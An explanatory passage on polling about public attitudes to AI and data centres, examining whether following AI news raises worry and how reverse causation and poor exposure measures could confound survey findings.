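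The rise in opposition to data centres suggests that opinion can move quickly when people see how an issue might affect them. Critics had linked data centres to higher electricity prices, and respondents could imagine one near their homes. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed data centres cited electricity costs as a reason, and 64% cited water use. People could learn about these effects from a newspaper, a neighbour or a bill. Very few could learn about an AI agent's behaviour except through the news, and they had fewer reasons to remember it.

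### People who follow AI news

If news coverage increases fear, people who see more of it might be more afraid. Polls that ask people how much they know about AI offer rough evidence on this. In YouGov's late-2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the group that reported knowing the most was also the most likely to be very excited, so people who say they know more about AI seem to have stronger feelings in both directions.

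The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how much they had heard, read or seen about AI, which comes closer to measuring how much they follow news about it than asking what they know. The results point in opposite directions depending on which groups one compares.

| Group, June–July 2026 | Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | Expected a negative effect on the country |
|---|---|---|
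| Did not use AI in the past month | 53% | 54% |
| Heavy users | 91% | 29% |
| Ages 18–29 | 89% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 69% | 30% |

Heavy users had heard more about AI than non-users and were less pessimistic, while young adults had heard more than older people and were more pessimistic. Hearing about AI therefore cannot be the main reason for both differences. Heavy users may also be influenced by their own experience of the product, and young adults by having most of their working lives ahead of them.

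Even if a survey recorded which newspapers people read and found that readers of AI news were more worried, it would not show whether the news made them worried or worry led them to read it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are already worried about AI. Half of them start following news about it, as do a quarter of the other 600, and the news changes nobody's mind. Of the 350 followers, 200 (57%) are worried, compared with 200 (31%) of the 650 people who don't follow the news. A pollster would find a 26-point gap, entirely because worried people were more likely to start following the news.

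Adjusting for age, education and party would not remove that gap. Interviewing the same people repeatedly helps more. Researchers could take people who were equally worried in the spring, divide them by how closely they followed AI news, and compare how much each group's worry had grown by the autumn. The closest followers might still differ in other ways, such as working in an industry that AI was beginning to change.

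Such a study would also need a better measure of exposure than people's general impressions of how much they have heard. When Annenberg asked the same respondents that question in spring and summer, their answers correlated at only 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people's exposure to AI news must have changed in those four months, but others were probably guessing both times, which would make a real effect of the news look smaller than it was.
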